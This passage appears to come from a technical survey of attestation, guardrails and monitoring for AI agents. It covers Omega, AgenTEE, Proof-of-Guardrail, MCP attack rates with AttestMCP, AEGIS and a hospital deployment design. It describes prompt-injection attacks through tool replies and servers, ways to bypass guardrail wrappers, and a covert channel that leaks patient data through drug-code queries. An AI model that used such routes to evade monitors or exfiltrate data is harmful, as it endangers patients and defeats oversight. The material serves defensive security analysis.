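Policies can name the permitted servers and functions, restrict the arguments, limit the number of calls or require the user's consent. For the hospital's record lookup, a rule might look like this:

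```
allow :- endpointIs("record_system")
       ∧ functionIs("get_record")
       ∧ le(numCalls("get_record"), 3)
```

This would stop a misled agent from looking up four hundred patients in a row, which a check on single calls would miss. The language can't check where an argument came from, so it can't replace the labels that CaMeL attaches to data. A measured policy can still contain a mistake. If the programmer misspelt the function's name in the last line, the rule might count calls to a function that doesn't exist and never reach its limit.

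In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, each turn took 5% to 20% less time on Omega than with a separate confidential VM for every agent. It took 7% longer on average than with ordinary VMs and 36% longer than with containers. Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works.

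However, the prototype didn't include the separation into privilege levels, and the evaluation also ran without the measured start-up. The paper estimates that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The tests therefore support the claims about speed, but they don't show that a hostile agent couldn't reach the program that checks its calls. The design also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured once Omega has approved it.

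### AgenTEE: separate evidence for each component

If the agent, the model and the tools come from different companies, each company may want protection from the others as well as from the machine's operator. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) puts the agent's runtime, the model and each outside application in separate confidential VMs on one device. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which calls these VMs realms.

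Each company first loads a public image into its realm. The realm then connects to the company and presents signed evidence. After that, the company sends its private material, such as weights or prompts. Before two realms exchange data, they check each other's evidence. They communicate through shared memory that the device's operating system cannot read.

No CCA hardware was on sale, so the researchers used OpenCCA, which imitates it, on an inexpensive development board. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models, GPT2-Medium and Llama-3.2-1B. The separation increased total time by less than 5.15% over ordinary processes. This percentage is only a rough guide to real devices, because the board was so slow that a typical chatbot answer from the Llama model took almost five minutes. The test measured only exchanges between agent and model, not tool calls.

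AgenTEE's evidence, as described, covers the public image, but the private material that an owner sends after start-up can include the agent's code. Another company could therefore confirm that it was dealing with the approved image, but not which tools the private code offered. Proving the tool list would require the public image to measure that code or restrict what it could do. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model, and they trust the part of the device that receives the user's input.

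### Proof-of-Guardrail: evidence that a check ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's requests or answers against safety rules. A company may advertise one and not run it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a user check whether the guardrail is running without seeing the agent's private instructions. The system places public rules around the agent's private code.

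1. The company puts an open-source guardrail inside an open-source wrapper and starts both in a TEE, which measures them.

2. The wrapper loads the private agent. Nothing measures the agent, but its inputs, outputs and tool calls have to pass through the wrapper.

3. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer.

4. The user compares the measurement with the published code and checks that the hash matches the conversation.

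The group tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and GPT-5.1 as the model. A changed line in the guardrail, a changed byte in the evidence and an altered answer failed the check in every trial. The paper gives the average delay as 34%, although the four figures in its results average 30%. Producing the evidence took another 0.1 seconds. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole system has to fit in the enclave's memory.

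Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest company can study it and search for harmful answers that pass. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may also be able to bypass the wrapper. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to text that cannot run as a program.

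Amazon both runs the machines and vouches for the evidence, so the system offers little protection from Amazon. The language model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the evidence shows that the wrapper sent them requests but doesn't show which models answered.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves unverified

Tool servers often belong to other organisations, and agents commonly connect to them through MCP. An MCP server declares its functions when a session starts. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) treats this declaration as an allowlist that keeps hidden functions out, but adds that MCP by itself cannot verify who sent a message or whether somebody altered it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, have less confidence in the declaration. They studied the specification from December 2024 and found three weaknesses:

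- A server describes its own capabilities, and nothing verifies or enforces the description. A server that offered only data at first can later ask the agent's model to answer a prompt.
- The server can label such a prompt as the user's. None of the three applications they examined showed users the difference.
- Replies from all servers enter the same conversation, so a reply from one server can cause a call to another.

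The experiment to measure the effect used 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers with three models from 2024. Of these scenarios, 312 were adapted from a benchmark called InjecAgent, 398 were adapted from AgentDojo, and 137 were written to exploit MCP itself. For comparison, the experiment also included the same tools connected directly, without MCP, with the same planted text.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points | Success with AttestMCP |
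|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool replies | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 8.7% |
| Prompts written by a server | Not possible | 67.2% | – | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 12.4% |

According to the paper's summary, MCP amplifies attack success by 23% to 41%. These figures are percentage-point differences for manipulated replies and attacks that spread between servers. In relative terms, success roughly tripled for attacks that spread between servers and doubled overall. The range leaves out instructions in retrieved data, where the difference was only 16.6 points.

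In *MCPSecBench* (2025), another benchmark, every type of attack on the protocol itself succeeded on all three platforms in a controlled setting.

The proposed remedy, AttestMCP, extends MCP. Each server gets a certificate that lists its permitted capabilities, and a code on every message shows which server sent it and whether it has changed. The agent's software marks prompts that come from a server and asks the user before passing data from one server to another. AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

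In AttestMCP, a company such as the maker of the agent's software checks who owns a server's web domain or software package and issues a certificate. Despite its name, AttestMCP contains no hardware attestation, and the certificate doesn't establish which program the server is running.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the drop from 52.8% to 12.4%. By default, AttestMCP asks the user to approve data transfers between servers. In a separate test of that setting, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. The 8.7% in the table matches the result for a strict ban on such transfers, under which the agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. The low attack success rate may therefore depend on a setting that makes the agent much less useful. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read each permission request carefully, and they didn't test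 attacks designed to defeat AttestMCP.

### Does an attested runtime keep the agent within its limits?

A vendor might argue that because the runtime is attested, the agent stays within its limits. The argument needs six premises:

1. The evidence is genuine and recent, and it comes from the machine that runs the agent.
2. It covers the tool list, the rules and every program that enforces them.
3. Nobody can change any of these without producing new evidence, which the developer checks.
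4. The agent can act only through the programs that enforce the rules.
5. Those programs have no flaw that lets the agent around them.
6. Any service that acts on the agent's behalf is under limits that the developer has also verified.

Even if all six are true, they don't show that a tool's answers are correct. Suppose the drug database runs in a TEE and presents valid evidence, but somebody has entered a false record. The database returns that the new blood thinner is safe with the patient's other medicines, and the agent writes a dangerous letter using only permitted calls. Forough and colleagues make the general point that an attested identity is different from truthfulness.

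Malicious instructions in a tool's reply are easier to block than false information. If `check_interaction` can return only "none", "moderate" or "severe", an attacker cannot insert an instruction into its reply. The reply could still be a false "none", and the hospital would need a second source or a pharmacist to catch that.

The third premise no longer holds if a rule changes after start-up, and Cloudflare's customers, for example, can replace handlers during a session. If a proxy rereads its allowlist for every request and nothing hashes the new version, fresh evidence will still contain the old measurement.

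One solution is to put the list in the VM's image and allow changes only through a restart. The new image has a different measurement, so the key broker won't release the key until the developer approves the new image. Alternatively, a measured program could extend a register with the hash of each new list before applying it. The register can't return to its earlier value while the VM runs, so the change leaves a trace even if the administrator restores the old list. But the developer will notice only at its next check, by which time the weights are already in the VM. The restart is safer for the hospital, whose list should rarely change.

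Omega's reports include the measured policies, so a user could detect a substituted policy when the result arrives, but the agent may already have acted by then.

### A chain of three services

The premise about other services becomes hard to satisfy when those services call further services. Suppose the hospital sends some letters through a translation service, which uses a printing company:

harness → translation service → printing company

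The harness, the translation service and the printing company's software all run in TEEs. The developer checks the harness's evidence directly. It can rely on the translation service only if the harness's measured code checks that service and refuses to continue after a failure. It can rely on the printing company's software only if the translation service's code checks it in the same way. If either the harness or the translation service records a failed check but continues anyway, as Bednar found on Venice's route, the developer can't rely on anything beyond that point. The developer also needs reference values for all three companies' software and has to keep up with their updates.

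When every check succeeds, the evidence identifies the software at each step, but it doesn't prove that the request still means what the doctor intended. If the translation service is itself an agent, it may follow an instruction hidden in the letter and ask the printing company to send a second copy to another address. Forough and colleagues conclude that no standard mechanism currently proves that the last action stayed within what the user authorised.

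Conventional services handle part of this with narrow credentials. The hospital could sign a permission to print this letter once, for one recipient. The printing company could then refuse a second copy without trusting the translator. The permission would not prevent a bad translation unless the hospital also signed the final text, which would require someone to read it first.

### The industry's case to NIST

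The Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware makers, cloud providers and software developers, made a stronger case for attestation in *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to NIST, the US standards agency. The consortium claims that running MCP servers in attested TEEs eliminates unapproved "shadow" servers, prevents tools and their configuration from being poisoned, and ensures that agents reach the right servers. It also recommends that agents check each other's attestation evidence before they share data, and that key brokers release credentials only to agents that pass attestation.

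The claim about shadow servers is correct if every agent refuses servers without acceptable evidence. The claim about poisoned tools is correct for tools altered after approval, if the measurement covers their configuration and description. It fails for a tool that was already malicious when the hospital approved it. The survey by Forough and colleagues lists such supply-chain attacks among the problems confidential computing does not solve, along with unsafe goals, misleading content from attested tools, denial of service, many side channels and the misuse of data that has left the TEE.

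The two documents differ most over agents that trick one another. The submission attributes such deception to a lack of attestation-based authentication, but an agent that has read a planted instruction still presents valid attestation evidence.

The submission acknowledges several practical problems. Authentication is optional in MCP, and some servers install more software each time they start, so the approved code may not be all that runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium accepts that existing ways of tying evidence to connections vary in quality and that attackers have relayed evidence through some of them. Many ordinary monitoring tools don't work with a TEE because it blocks outside access to its memory.

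### Attesting what the agent did

Evidence about an agent's actions could fill some of the gap left by evidence about its software. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built for scientific computing clusters that produces such evidence every second. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and programs it may use, and how much data it may send. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel record what the agent does, and a collector signs the record. A central verifier compares the record with the profile and can slow, suspend or end the agent's job.

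AEGIS detected four types of attack in all three trials of each, typically after half a second. In a separate set of simulated attacks, the profile rules caught three of the four types, and detecting the fourth required a list of known malicious patterns. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions.

AEGIS detects a violation after it has begun. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes had left before detection. Losing that much of a scientific dataset or a model's weights is negligible, but a patient's number and infection result fit in four bytes, so the hospital still needs a proxy that refuses the connection before any data leaves.

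The signatures also come from software on the cluster, and the design depends on that machine's kernel, the collector and the job scheduler being trustworthy. An outsider who distrusts the operator therefore has little reason to trust the record. Running the collector inside a confidential VM and measuring it might address this, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

Sokolov proposes action evidence packages, which would tie such a record to hardware. A package contains what the agent did, who authorised it and what happened, and the hardware's signature covers a hash of the outcome. A verifier then judges the authorisation and the machine separately, since an action might be properly authorised but come from a machine whose measurements don't match. The idea is at an earlier stage than AEGIS because the test used an emulated TPM, an invented action and a simplified verifier.

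| System | What it attests to | Basis of trust | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Software, policy, request and result | AMD processor and NVIDIA GPU | Prototype without its internal separation |
| AgenTEE | Each component's public image | Arm CCA | Prototype on imitation hardware |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Guardrail, question and answer | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Working prototype |
| AttestMCP | A server's permitted capabilities | Certificates, no hardware | Prototype |
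| AEGIS | Observed files, connections and programs | Cluster's own software | Working prototype |
| Action evidence packages | An action and the machine's state | TPM, so far emulated | Proposal with a small test |

### The hospital's design, from start-up to a refused connection

The hospital could combine these ideas with the earlier controls as follows. "Available" means the hospital can buy or install the part now, and "missing" means none of the products or research systems described so far provides it.

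| Stage | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The hospital publishes a reproducible image with the harness, typed tools, call rules, proxy and address list, but no shell or remote login | Available, except that some firmware is closed |
| Start-up | The processor and the VM's software measure everything in the image | Available |
| GPU | The VM checks the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted session | Available |
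| Verification | The developer requires current firmware, the expected measurements and a processor on its list | Available, but somebody has to compile the list |
| Key release | The broker sends the key, and the VM decrypts the weights | Available |
| Locking | The VM closes its start-up connections and accepts no rule changes until it restarts | Available only as separate parts |
| Tool call | A program outside the model's control checks each call against the measured rules | Prototype, in Omega |
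| Separation | Hardware keeps each tool away from the harness and the rule checker | Available with several confidential VMs; missing inside one |
| Outside services | Every service in a chain supplies evidence tied to the same request | Missing |
| Refused connection | The proxy blocks an unlisted address and logs the attempt | Available |
| Proof of the refusal | A signed report ties the log entry to the rules in force | Prototype, in parts |
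| Meaning | Evidence shows that a permitted call still does what the doctor asked | Missing |

Suppose a malformed reply from the drug database exploits a flaw in `check_interaction` and starts an attacker's program. The program tries to send a patient's record to `attacker.example`. The kernel blocks the direct connection because only the proxy may use the network. The program then tries the proxy, which refuses the request without resolving the name because it isn't on the proxy's list. The developer can know in advance that both attempts will fail, because the evidence covers the kernel, the proxy and the list, and the lock prevents changes. If the program also takes over the kernel, only the host's firewall can still block the connection, and the evidence doesn't cover that firewall.

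A patient attacker would use the permitted connection instead. `check_interaction` sends two drug codes to the outside database. If the hospital's list contains 4,096 drugs, each code can carry 12 bits:

2 codes × 12 bits = 24 bits per query

A patient's number and infection result take up 28 bits, which would fit in two queries that look normal. Whoever controlled the database could read those bits in its log.

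The hospital can close this route by copying the drug database into the VM's image. The measurement would then cover the data as well as the software, and the agent would no longer depend on evidence from an outside supplier. The running agent would need connections only to the hospital's own record system, letter queue and chat window. Each update, perhaps once a month, would change the measurement, so the developer would have to approve a new value.
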